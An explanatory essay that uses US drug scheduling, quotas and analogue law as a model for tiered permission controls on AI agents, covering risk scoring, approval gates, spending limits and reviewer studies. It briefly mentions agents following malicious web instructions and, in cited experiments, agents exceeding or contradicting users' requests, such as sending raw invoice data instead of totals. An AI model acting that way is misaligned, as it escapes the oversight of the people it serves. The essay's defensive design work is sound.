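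Nutt replied that an explicit ranking, even an imperfect one, improves on the unsystematic judgments it would replace. The original paper had also acknowledged that availability and legal status affect harm, and that it scored no benefits. *European rating of drug harms* (van Amsterdam, Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) partly answers the worry that the numbers came from one small panel. Forty experts from across the European Union scored the same drugs and gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack cocaine 50. But Nutt and Phillips took part in both studies, and the second group used the same criteria, so the agreement is better evidence that experts score consistently than that the criteria are right.

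The objection about present laws also applies to agents. If a person checks every payment an agent proposes, the payment tool may never have caused harm. A builder who then scored the tool as harmless and removed the check would repeat the mistake of the government that lifted the ban. The builder should instead score each action as if no controls were in place.

### The usual criteria for agent actions

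Schemes for rating agent actions tend to use the same four criteria. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action. A rescheduled meeting is easy to move back, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Reach is how many people, records or systems the action affects. Data sensitivity is how much harm a leak of the information would cause, and payroll records are one example of sensitive data. Outside visibility is whether the action has an effect beyond the organization, where the organization can't easily correct a mistake. An employee can fix a wrong figure in a draft email, but a customer who receives the email may act on it.

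The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which rates whole agents, uses a longer list. It scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3:

| What the dimensions concern | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| How independently the agent works | Autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling (whether one action sets off others), control over other agents |
| What it can do and to whom | Action authority, system reach, blast radius (the scale of possible harm), reversibility |
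| What it knows and can pass on | Data sensitivity, persistence (how long it remembers), aggregation (harm from combining pieces of information), data egress paths (ways for data to leave) |

The framework averages an agent's scores, weighting all the dimensions equally, but under its "critical dimension" rule a single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Its example of a system that supports human decisions averages only 1.42, but the system goes in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated clinical or financial data and so gets a 3 for data sensitivity.

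The average score never affects an agent's tier. An agent qualifies for Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1, which makes its average exactly 1. It goes in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, but the average can't reach 1.5 unless some score is above 1. Apart from a separate adjustment for autonomy, the tier is therefore just the agent's highest score. Changing the weights of the dimensions would change the average but not the tier.

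ARC defends the rule by arguing that no number of safe properties should offset a dangerous one. That is reasonable for an agent that controls a surgical robot, but under this rule the tiers separate agents poorly. Of the seven kinds of agent in the worked examples, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2, because it has session memory and access to confidential code.

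The framework has written definitions, which the FDA lacks for its central term, but its own example seems to depart from them. The rubric gives an agent with "full transaction execution authority" a 3 for action authority, yet the example transaction agent, which executes purchases and payments, gets a 1. A score of 3 would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. There may be an unstated reason, such as a limit on what this agent can buy, and ARC acknowledges that different users will score differently. Either way, a rubric needs worked examples that follow it, and someone other than the original scorer should check them.

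### Scoring the office agent

The four usual criteria are enough to show how weights affect a list of actions. The table below gives each of the office agent's ten actions a score from 1 to 3 on each criterion, using definitions adapted from ARC. Depending on the criterion, a 3 means that nobody can undo the action, it affects the whole company, it involves regulated or highly sensitive data, or an outsider receives its effect directly. The scores are illustrative and assume no controls. They are for ordinary use of each tool, except that "run code" has no ordinary use and so gets a 3 on every criterion.

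An action is in the low tier if its average is below 1.5, the medium tier if it is at least 1.5 but below 2.25, and the high tier if it is 2.25 or above. The averages in the second-to-last column weight the four criteria equally. Those in the last column raise the weight of data sensitivity from 25 to 50 percent and divide the rest equally among the other three.

| Action | Hard to undo | Reach | Data | Outside effect | Equal weights | Data at 50% |
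|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25, low | 1.50, **medium** |
| Read the whole payroll | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.00, medium | 2.33, **high** |
| Read an email | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25, low | 1.50, **medium** |
| Draft an email | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25, low | 1.50, **medium** |
| Email one outsider | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.25, high | 2.17, **medium** |
| Share a file with an outsider | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00, medium | 2.00, medium |
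| Move a team meeting | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25, low | 1.17, low |
| Pay an invoice | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.25, high | 2.17, **medium** |
| Delete several records with no copy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00, medium | 2.00, medium |
| Run code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00, high | 3.00, high |

Six of the ten actions switch tier. Reading the payroll moves up to high, which a company worried about leaks would want. Searching files, reading email and drafting email move up to medium, but only because they land exactly on the boundary. Other weights matter less. If the builder instead gives half the weight to whether an action is hard to undo, only deleting records switches, rising from medium to high with an average of 2.33.

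The most worrying change for the builder is that payments and outside email drop to medium when data sensitivity gets more weight, even though neither action has become safer. Their moderate data scores now count for more and, as can happen in any weighted average, partly offset the fact that nobody can take back the money or the message.

Using the highest score instead, as ARC in effect does, would prevent this by keeping payments and outside email in the high tier whatever the weights. But reading the payroll, sharing a file, deleting records and running code would also be in the high tier. The other four actions would be medium and the low tier would be empty, so even reading an email would require the controls meant for moderate risks.

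A builder can avoid both problems by keeping the weighted average and adding a floor, such as a rule that any action that can't be undone and directly affects an outsider is always in the high tier. With data sensitivity at 50 percent, this floor would keep payments and outside email in the high tier, and the payroll's score would put it there too. The floor is itself a judgment, but it is a short written rule that a colleague can dispute, whereas the FDA's staff have no such rule for "potential for abuse".

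The individual scores also involve judgment. Reading the payroll gets 1 for "hard to undo" because a lookup changes nothing. Someone else might give it 3, since nobody can make a leaked salary secret again. That change would raise its average from 2.00 to 2.50 and put it in the high tier even with equal weights. The first score covers only the lookup, while the second includes the leak that could follow, so the rubric should specify which to score.

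All four criteria describe how bad the harm could be, but hazard also depends on how likely the harm is. Two payment tools could have identical scores in the table even if the agent using one pays the wrong supplier once in a hundred invoices and the agent using the other does so once in a hundred thousand. A builder can estimate these rates by running the agent on test invoices. The estimate will hold only for invoices like the ones in the test, and it won't cover invoices that a supplier writes to mislead the agent.

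## Setting the controls that go with each tier

A tier has no effect until someone attaches controls to it. The scoring exercise put payments and outside email in the office agent's high tier, but that label alone would not stop the agent from making a payment. Drug law attaches five main kinds of control to its schedules, each with a counterpart in agent software: registration, production quotas, prescription rules, secure storage and record-keeping. Quotas deserve the closest look because economists who have studied them argue that they contribute to shortages of legitimate medicines.

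### What each schedule requires

Some controls apply to every schedule. Besides registering, companies and professionals who handle controlled drugs must generally count their stock at least every two years and keep records of what they receive and supply. Other controls depend on the schedule:

| Schedule | Yearly production quota | Prescriptions and refills | Storage by manufacturers and distributors |
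|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | No prescriptions | Safe or vault |
| II | Yes | Prescription with no refills | Safe or vault |
| III and IV | No | Up to five refills within six months | Locked cage or similar secure area |
| V | No | Refills as the prescriber authorizes | Locked cage or similar secure area |

Refill limits cap how much a doctor can authorize in a single decision. A doctor can allow up to five refills on a Schedule III prescription but none on a Schedule II prescription. The doctor may, however, write several Schedule II prescriptions at once to cover up to 90 days.

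When a Claude Code user answers "yes, and don't ask again", the saved rule works like a prescription with unlimited refills. An agent's builder could instead make an approval to move meetings expire after a week and an approval to export the payroll cover only one export.

The other drug controls also have agent versions:

| Drug control | Agent control | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
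| Registration | Vetted access | Only the finance team's agent can use the payment tool |
| Production quota | Rate and spending limits | At most 40 payments a day |
| Prescription and refill rules | Approval gates, with approvals that expire | A manager approves each payment to a new supplier |
| Locked storage | Narrow credentials | The agent's access token opens the calendar but not the payroll |
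| Records and stock counts | Logs | The software records every call, its arguments and who approved it |

A high tier usually needs several of these controls. For payments, vetted access keeps unvetted agents away from the tool, and an approval gate gives a person a chance to spot a wrong payment. If the person misses it, a spending limit caps the loss and a log helps the company find out what happened. For file searches, a log may be enough.

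### How drug quotas work

*Bound by Quota*, a Brookings Institution report (Wosińska and Graham, 2026), describes three main kinds of quota. The aggregate production quota caps how many kilograms of a substance the country may make in a year. A manufacturing quota caps how much of it a particular facility may make. A procurement quota caps how much a facility may obtain to turn into tablets or vials.

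Their simplified example is hydromorphone, an opioid that hospitals use for severe pain. The national cap is 2,000 kilograms, and two ingredient makers hold manufacturing quotas totaling 1,600 kilograms. A tablet factory that buys from them needs its own procurement quota. Across all substances, the DEA was already making about 4,000 decisions a year on individual facilities before it began splitting quotas into subcategories in 2023.

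The Controlled Substances Act requires the national cap to cover the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, exports, and reserve stocks. The FDA sends the DEA a yearly estimate of medical and scientific need, according to a speaker at a Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting (2025). The DEA combines this estimate with other information and, according to Wosińska and Graham, relies heavily on past sales. For five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl, a 2018 law also requires the DEA to estimate diversion and lower the cap accordingly.

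Production caps are meant to keep factories from making more than legitimate users need, since the surplus could reach the illegal market. But the caps can change unpredictably. Anson (2026) reports in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* that the DEA published the 2026 caps 35 days after a December 1 deadline. It raised the morphine cap by 10.5 percent, little more than a month after proposing a small cut.

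### The argument that quotas contribute to shortages

Wosińska and Graham object mainly that a cap can hide the demand it blocks. Suppose patients need 110 kilograms of a drug and the cap is 100. Manufacturers can sell only 100, so the sales figures suggest that 100 is enough, and the DEA may set the next cap at the same level.

Quotas are also hard to move once the DEA has assigned them. If a factory breaks down, its owner has a reason to hold on to the unused quota, because past production affects future allocations. The DEA generally says it can't reassign the quota unless the owner gives it up. It can raise the national cap, but that requires a public rulemaking that may take months. Of the 383 national caps it issued from 2021 through 2025, it changed only 20 mid-year, and six of those changes were cuts.

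Attention-deficit medicines show how a shortage can spread. Prescriptions for Adderall had been rising when an important factory ran into trouble. As Adderall ran short, doctors switched patients to Concerta and Vyvanse. The DEA had assumed stable demand when it set the caps for those drugs, and they ran short too.

The DEA has disputed its responsibility for shortages. Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* cites a 2015 GAO audit, which found that the agency answered manufacturers' quota applications late every year from 2001 through 2014. Manufacturers said the delays caused or worsened shortages, which the DEA denied. During the later Adderall shortage, the DEA and the FDA pointed out that manufacturers had used only about 70 percent of their amphetamine quota in 2022.

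That figure is good evidence that the national cap was not the only obstacle. The quota system may still have contributed, because one factory may hold quota it can't use while another has spare machines and no quota. Wosińska and Graham explain convincingly how the rules can prolong a shortage, but they don't estimate how many shortages would have happened without those rules. Drugs with no quotas, such as amoxicillin, also run short.

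Quotas may also have done little to end the prescription opioid crisis. The DEA approved large quota increases in the years before and during it. Wosińska and Graham credit later progress mostly to prescription monitoring, new medical guidelines and prosecutions of "pill mills", clinics that prescribe opioids improperly.

In May 2026 the DEA proposed to collect more data on manufacturers' production cycles and split some quotas further. Wosińska and Graham (2026) replied in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, a letter published by Brookings (2026), that the DEA had misdiagnosed the problem. They blame the system's complexity and the DEA's delays, which more data would not fix. Wosińska has since proposed, in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, moving all responsibility for the quotas to the FDA.

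An agent's limits can fail in the same way. Suppose the office agent may make 40 payments a day and always makes 40. A builder who looks only at completed payments would conclude that 40 is enough, even if the agent tries to make 55. But the permission check can record the 15 refused calls, so the builder can see blocked demand that the DEA can't see in sales figures. Someone still has to examine the refusals, because the agent may have been retrying a duplicate payment.

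Short time windows cause trouble too. In 2024 the DEA released procurement quotas in quarterly portions, then dropped the practice within months after delays and other problems threatened the morphine supply. A limit of $600 a day allows $18,000 over 30 days, but it would block a single $900 invoice even if the agent had spent nothing all month. Wosińska and Graham recommend letting manufacturers carry unused quota into the next year and keeping a reserve that the DEA can release quickly. A builder could do both with a spending limit.

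Even a well-set limit counts good and bad payments alike. An agent stuck in a loop could use up the day's allowance on duplicate payments and leave nothing for a real supplier. The limit caps the damage, but other controls have to improve the individual decisions.

### Vetting the holder

The DEA can add conditions to registration for riskier ways of handling drugs. On November 30, 2026, it issued a final rule that lets qualified clinicians obtain a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have not first seen in person, according to *DEA final rule creates long-awaited special registration for telemedicine prescribing* (Landi, 2026). The rule adds record-keeping and monitoring duties to guard against improper prescribing and diversion.

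An AI developer can vet holders in a similar way. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave them access so they could secure their own software. Vetting suits this case because a request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Checking who is asking might distinguish the two when checking the request alone can't.

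Vetting keeps the model from legitimate users the developer hasn't selected, as DEA registration would if the agency admitted only a few hospitals. It also doesn't make each call safe, because a trustworthy organization can still run an agent that misunderstands its task or follows a malicious instruction on a web page.

Narrow credentials limit what such an agent can reach. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use coding agents on shared computers. The system creates a new credential for the scientist at the start of each session. The agent's jobs carry the scientist's identity, so the computing facility can trace them and hold the agent to the scientist's own privileges. This is still broader than least privilege, because a task may need only a few of those privileges. The case studies show the system working as designed, but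 they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

Logs are easy to neglect because they don't stop anything. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey also found that 70 percent let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Many companies have therefore removed approval requirements without having a full log to check afterward.

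### Permission designs in use

The simplest tiered designs have two levels. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that authorizes internal tools in advance and asks the user before each use of an external one. This is easy to understand, but a tool's origin is only a rough guide to its hazard. If a builder counted all the company's own systems as internal, the office agent could delete records without asking but would have to ask before checking a supplier's opening hours.

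*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) adds a level in between. The agent performs low-risk actions automatically, announces medium-risk actions and goes ahead unless the user cancels within a short time, and waits for approval of high-risk ones. The middle tier would suit moving a team meeting, which someone can easily move back. But if nobody is watching, medium-risk actions go ahead unchecked, just as low-risk ones do.

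The order in which software checks its rules also affects the outcome. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend checking deny rules first, then allow rules, and sending everything else to a person. Claude Code checks its ask rules before its allow rules. Suppose a builder allows the email tool but wants the agent to ask before writing to outsiders. Under Huang and Zhou's order, the general allow rule would match first and a message to an outsider would go out without approval, so the builder would have to narrow that rule to internal addresses. In Claude Code, an ask rule for outside addresses would take effect first, if the software could recognize those addresses.

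Some designs add another layer above the ordinary rules. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that decides whether to allow, prompt or deny each call. It can apply fixed safety checks before the user's rules, and a broad allow rule can't override restrictions set for a particular task. A company could use such a layer to bar the office agent from changing its own permissions, whatever an employee later allows.

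Coding agents also let users choose a mode, which changes how often the agent asks for permission. Huang and Zhou describe Claude Code's modes as ranging from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that in auto mode, the agent can read and edit project files without asking, while a classifier model decides whether to permit each shell command. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results, presumably so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it directly. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses some of the actions it should block.

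*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that OpenAI's Codex combines approval modes and written rules with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. Huang and Zhou argue that the sandbox makes Codex's "full-auto" mode possible because it limits the damage from a bad command. The sandbox can limit that damage only if the user has configured it correctly.

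If an employee gets tired of approving file searches and switches to a mode without prompts, the prompts for payments disappear too. The employee needs a way to relax the controls on the low tier alone, just as a regulator can relax the rules for cough syrup without changing those for fentanyl.

### How well people review requests

An approval gate works only if the person pays attention to the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind, 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

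Developers who carefully checked the agent's code were not much more careful about its actions. Of those who reviewed most or all of the code closely, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. Chance could explain that difference. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code later may not reveal the harm.

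Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review requests more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

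These are the developers' own accounts, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. The survey also can't show how many of the approved actions were harmful. A developer working on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it may have good reason to skim.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured mistakes directly by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has little reason to refuse.

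Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

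Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The consequence display did better than the log, but only 20 people used each display, so the difference could be due to chance.

Reviewers missed about a third of risky requests when they had a full log and more than half when they had a short description. The claim that reviewers miss about a third of risky commands at approval prompts therefore matches only the full-log row of this table. The requests concerned email, documents and purchasing, so the study can't establish a rate for typed commands. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

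The usual explanation for careless approvals is approval fatigue, in which people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper explains that some users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

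But reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

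The people with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since they had fewer prompts to answer. They may have assumed that requests that passed their own rules were probably fine, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't establish the cause.

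People may also approve requests because they are tired of answering, so a saved approval may not reflect a lasting preference. For this reason, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise builders not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Their paper, *Let the Agent Do It?*, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. An expiry date on saved approvals, like the limit on prescription refills, would at least make people reconsider.

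### When asking is worth the cost

A builder can compare what a prompt is likely to save with what it costs. The agent should ask when

probability of harm × share of harms the reviewer catches × loss > cost of asking

Suppose one payment in 2,000 is harmful, a harmful payment loses $10,000, and the reviewer catches two thirds of them. Asking costs $1, which pays for one minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The expected saving is

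1/2,000 × 2/3 × $10,000 = $3.33

The prompt saves more than three times what it costs. Now suppose the reviewer is tired and catches only 15 percent:

1/2,000 × 0.15 × $10,000 = $0.75

The prompt now costs more than it saves, although the payments are as dangerous as before. With these figures, it would break even if the reviewer caught 20 percent of harmful payments.

The same calculation shows why an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose one meeting change in 100 is a mistake that costs $20 to fix. A reviewer who catches two thirds of these mistakes saves about 13 cents per prompt, which is less than the prompt costs. Trivial prompts may do more damage by making the reviewer less careful with payments. If enough of them cut the catch rate for payments from two thirds to 15 percent, each payment prompt would go from gaining $2.33 to losing 25 cents.

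Asking a reviewer also costs money when the reviewer wrongly refuses a request. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14 percent of legitimate requests when they used the consequence display. If each wrong refusal cost $20 to fix, that would add about $2.83 to the average cost of a prompt, far more than the 55 cents for 33 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The display would still narrowly pay for itself in the payment example, where catching 76 percent of harms saves $3.79.

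The catch rate is the hardest number to estimate. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who sees one harmful payment in 2,000 will probably catch a smaller share of the harmful ones. A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate by occasionally inserting fake harmful requests and automatically blocking any that a reviewer approves.

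When a gate costs more than it saves, the builder needs to change one of the other numbers in the calculation rather than simply remove the gate and let the agent continue. In the payment example, the expected loss is $5 per payment with no gate, and still $4.25 with a reviewer who catches 15 percent of bad payments.

Approvers can catch more dangerous commands when they have better information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their files were less likely to approve destructive commands. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each shell command in a sandbox first, so that the approver can judge its actual effects, and rolling it back if the approver refuses. Rollback would restore a deleted file, but it would not recall an email that has already reached a customer.

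A spending limit reduces the loss instead. Suppose the office agent can pay at most $1,000 without approval, and one payment in 2,000 is still harmful. The expected loss on an unreviewed payment is then at most 50 cents, so an approval prompt that costs $1 isn't justified, even if the reviewer would catch every harmful payment. The agent can make those payments alone and ask only about larger ones, which leaves the reviewer with fewer requests and more reason to read each one.

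## Dealing with actions that are not on the list

These controls apply only to actions that someone has already put in a tier. Software companies release new tools, and chemists make new drugs, faster than anyone can rate them, so each one falls under the default rule until someone rates it.

US drug law permits unlisted substances by default, which gives chemists a reason to alter controlled drugs. Changing a few atoms may produce an unlisted molecule with much the same effect. Shops can sell it openly until the DEA identifies it, gathers evidence and lists it, and by then the chemists may have another version ready. Legislators have tried four remedies: listing new drugs faster, treating close copies as if they were listed, listing whole chemical families in advance, and banning everything that hasn't been approved.

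### Emergency scheduling

Since 1984 the DEA has been able to put a substance in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the usual eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. The DEA must notify HHS and publish its plan at least 30 days ahead, but it can skip the full scientific evaluation and formal rulemaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026), an order lasts up to two years, the DEA can extend it by one year if permanent scheduling is under way, and courts cannot review it.

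An emergency order can place a drug only in Schedule I, so even a drug that turns out to be fairly mild gets the strictest controls in the meantime. The order also doesn't speed up the full evaluation. In March 2022 the DEA asked HHS to evaluate five "designer" benzodiazepines, unapproved relatives of Xanax, and in July 2023 it issued a temporary order. According to the DEA's final rule, which permanently added the drugs to the eCFR in 2026, HHS replied in June 2025, about five weeks before the order was due to expire. The DEA had to extend the order for another year to finish the work. Otherwise the five drugs would have become unlisted again, and so permitted, before the process was complete.

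Congress once set the opposite default. In 2000 it told the Attorney General to schedule GHB, a sedative, and said the drug would be scheduled automatically if she missed the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025).

### A ten-year delay: 7-OH

The DEA took ten years to use its emergency power against 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH. Kratom leaves contain traces of this opioid, and manufacturers can make much more of it from mitragynine, another compound in the leaf. Gas stations and smoke shops sell it in tablets and gummies. In 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule both compounds, but it withdrew the plan after receiving many comments. It did not try again until July 2026. US poison centers received 593 reports of exposure to 7-OH in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *DEA Reevaluates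 Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*).

The DEA wanted to control concentrated 7-OH without banning the leaf, so it needed a threshold. Its July proposal would have controlled processed products with more than 0.05 percent 7-OH or more than 1 milligram "in the article". The lawyer Brian Malkin (2026) points out in *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16* that the DEA did not define "article". A bottle of 50 one-gram tablets with 0.4 milligrams of 7-OH in each would be below both limits if the article is a tablet, but would contain 20 times the permitted amount if the article is the bottle.

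The DEA has since replaced that wording. A temporary order filed on December 4, 2026, and due to take effect on December 9, covers solids with more than 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram and liquids with more than 1 milligram per milliliter. It also covers products with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH, according to EconoTimes (2026). The ratio helps catch products enriched with 7-OH. A one-gram tablet with 0.9 milligrams of 7-OH and 50 milligrams of mitragynine is below the concentration limit, but the order covers it because its ratio is only about 56 to 1.

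The DEA moved somewhat faster against three chemical relatives of 7-OH. It notified HHS in December 2025 and listed them in August 2026, according to its order amending the eCFR. The DEA had not found MGM-16, one of the three, on sale, but a vendor's website listed it for future sale, and the agency wanted to close the loophole before manufacturers used it.

That order had a mistake of its own. The DEA listed another of the three, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, with no threshold, before it knew which existing products the entry would cover. A kratom trade group sued to stop the order from applying to leaf products with incidental traces of the compound. HHS then reported evidence that some kratom products may contain such traces, and the December order gives the compound the same threshold as 7-OH.

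### When the available tiers don't fit: xylazine

Acting faster would not be enough to deal with xylazine, a sedative for large animals that dealers mix with fentanyl. It was involved in 6,096 US drug deaths in 2023, according to a March 2026 letter from the Drug Enforcement Administration to the Senate. But an emergency order would put xylazine in Schedule I, which would end its ordinary use by vets.

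The normal process could put xylazine in Schedule III, but the Controlled Substances Act would then let an "ultimate user" possess it for an animal only if the animal belongs to that person or to someone in the same household. Ranchers, farmers and wildlife workers often treat animals that don't meet this condition. The DEA cannot change the definition of "ultimate user", so it has asked Congress to change it and put xylazine in Schedule III at the same time.

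Members of Congress first proposed such a bill in March 2023. A few senators blocked an earlier version on a procedural point, according to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Xylazine legislation to be considered by new Congress*. The House passed the current version on September 16, 2026, as reported in News 12's *House passes bill to classify xylazine as Schedule III controlled substance* (2026). Xylazine was still not on any federal schedule then.

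Filter's *Congress Poised to Schedule Xylazine, Because Otherwise the DEA Will Do It* reports that xylazine has been dwindling in the drug supply since early 2025 and that medetomidine, another veterinary sedative, has taken its place. Nabarun Dasgupta, who runs a drug-checking program at the University of North Carolina, told Congress that dealers switched as a direct result of Pennsylvania's decision to schedule xylazine. He opposes the federal bill, and dealers may have had other reasons, such as price. DEA laboratories also still found xylazine in more than a quarter of their fentanyl powder samples in 2025. But a law that names only xylazine would not restrict medetomidine.

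### Treating copies as if they were listed

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 is meant to cover copies of scheduled drugs before anyone lists them. An analogue must have a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require evidence that it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. The law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug. Sellers have responded by labeling their products as bath salts or plant food and marking them "not for human consumption", which forces prosecutors to prove what the seller actually intended.

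The Act does not define "substantially similar", and chemists can disagree about which drugs qualify. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug alphaethyltryptamine after experts disagreed about whether its structure was close enough to those of two controlled hallucinogens. The court held that the definition was too vague to apply to that drug. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects people who didn't know what they were selling, but it doesn't establish how similar two drugs must be.

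A conviction doesn't add the drug to a list. The next prosecutor has to call chemists and prove again that the drug is similar to a listed one, and a manufacturer who wants to obey the law can't look up an official answer on whether the drug is covered.

A test of structure alone would also group naloxone, the overdose antidote, with the opioids it resembles, which is a good reason to consider effects as well. But there may be little evidence of a new street drug's effects until people have taken it.

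### Listing a whole family: fentanyl

A class-wide rule replaces the judgment about similarity with a chemical definition. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to put "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order covered molecules that differ from fentanyl at one or more of five places in its structure. A chemist can check a new molecule against that description without knowing what it does to people.

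The Congressional Research Service estimates that the definition covers thousands of molecules. Other estimates run as high as 24 million, of which scientists had evaluated only a few dozen. Such totals come from multiplying the number of options at each place where the molecule can vary. With 30 options at each of five places, there would be 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible molecules. Most of them will probably never be made, so 24 million greatly overstates the number of drugs that dealers might sell.

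But the size of the class caused a legal problem. To schedule a drug permanently, the DEA must make findings about its abuse and medical use, and it had no evidence on most of these molecules. The Congressional Research Service thinks this is probably why the agency never began to schedule the whole class permanently, although it did list some members one by one. Congress extended the temporary order in February 2020 and then several more times, eventually to September 2025. In July 2025, after more than seven years of temporary controls, Congress passed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which put the class in Schedule I permanently. Unlike the DEA, Congress can schedule drugs without making findings.

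The class ban seems to have discouraged dealers from inventing new variants. A 2021 GAO review found that law enforcement encounters with these substances fell by almost 90 percent between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising over the same period, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which was already in Schedule II and which dealers continued to sell.

Critics object that a definition based on structure puts harmless molecules in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, along with deadly ones. They add that Schedule I makes the harmless ones hard to study, even though one might be a better antidote. The HALT Fentanyl Act partly addresses this by making it easier for some researchers to register. The risk of restricting harmless molecules seems acceptable for relatives of fentanyl, because many of the known ones are very potent, but it would be harder to justify for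 a family whose known members were mostly mild.

Even a broad class doesn't cover drugs from other families. Nitazenes are potent opioids built on a different chemical core, so the fentanyl definition doesn't include them. The Congressional Record index entry *Controlled Substances Act* lists a 2026 House bill that would schedule nitazenes permanently.

### Banning whatever nobody has approved

The United Kingdom went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act bans the production, import and supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food, and drugs already controlled stay under the older law. Possession for personal use is not an offense under the Act, except in prisons and similar institutions.

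A chemist gains nothing under this law by altering a molecule if the new one is still psychoactive. But people still argue about what the definition and exemptions cover. The government's advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen the blood vessels, were outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017, prosecutions over nitrous oxide failed because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the exemption for medicines did not cover canisters sold for recreational use.

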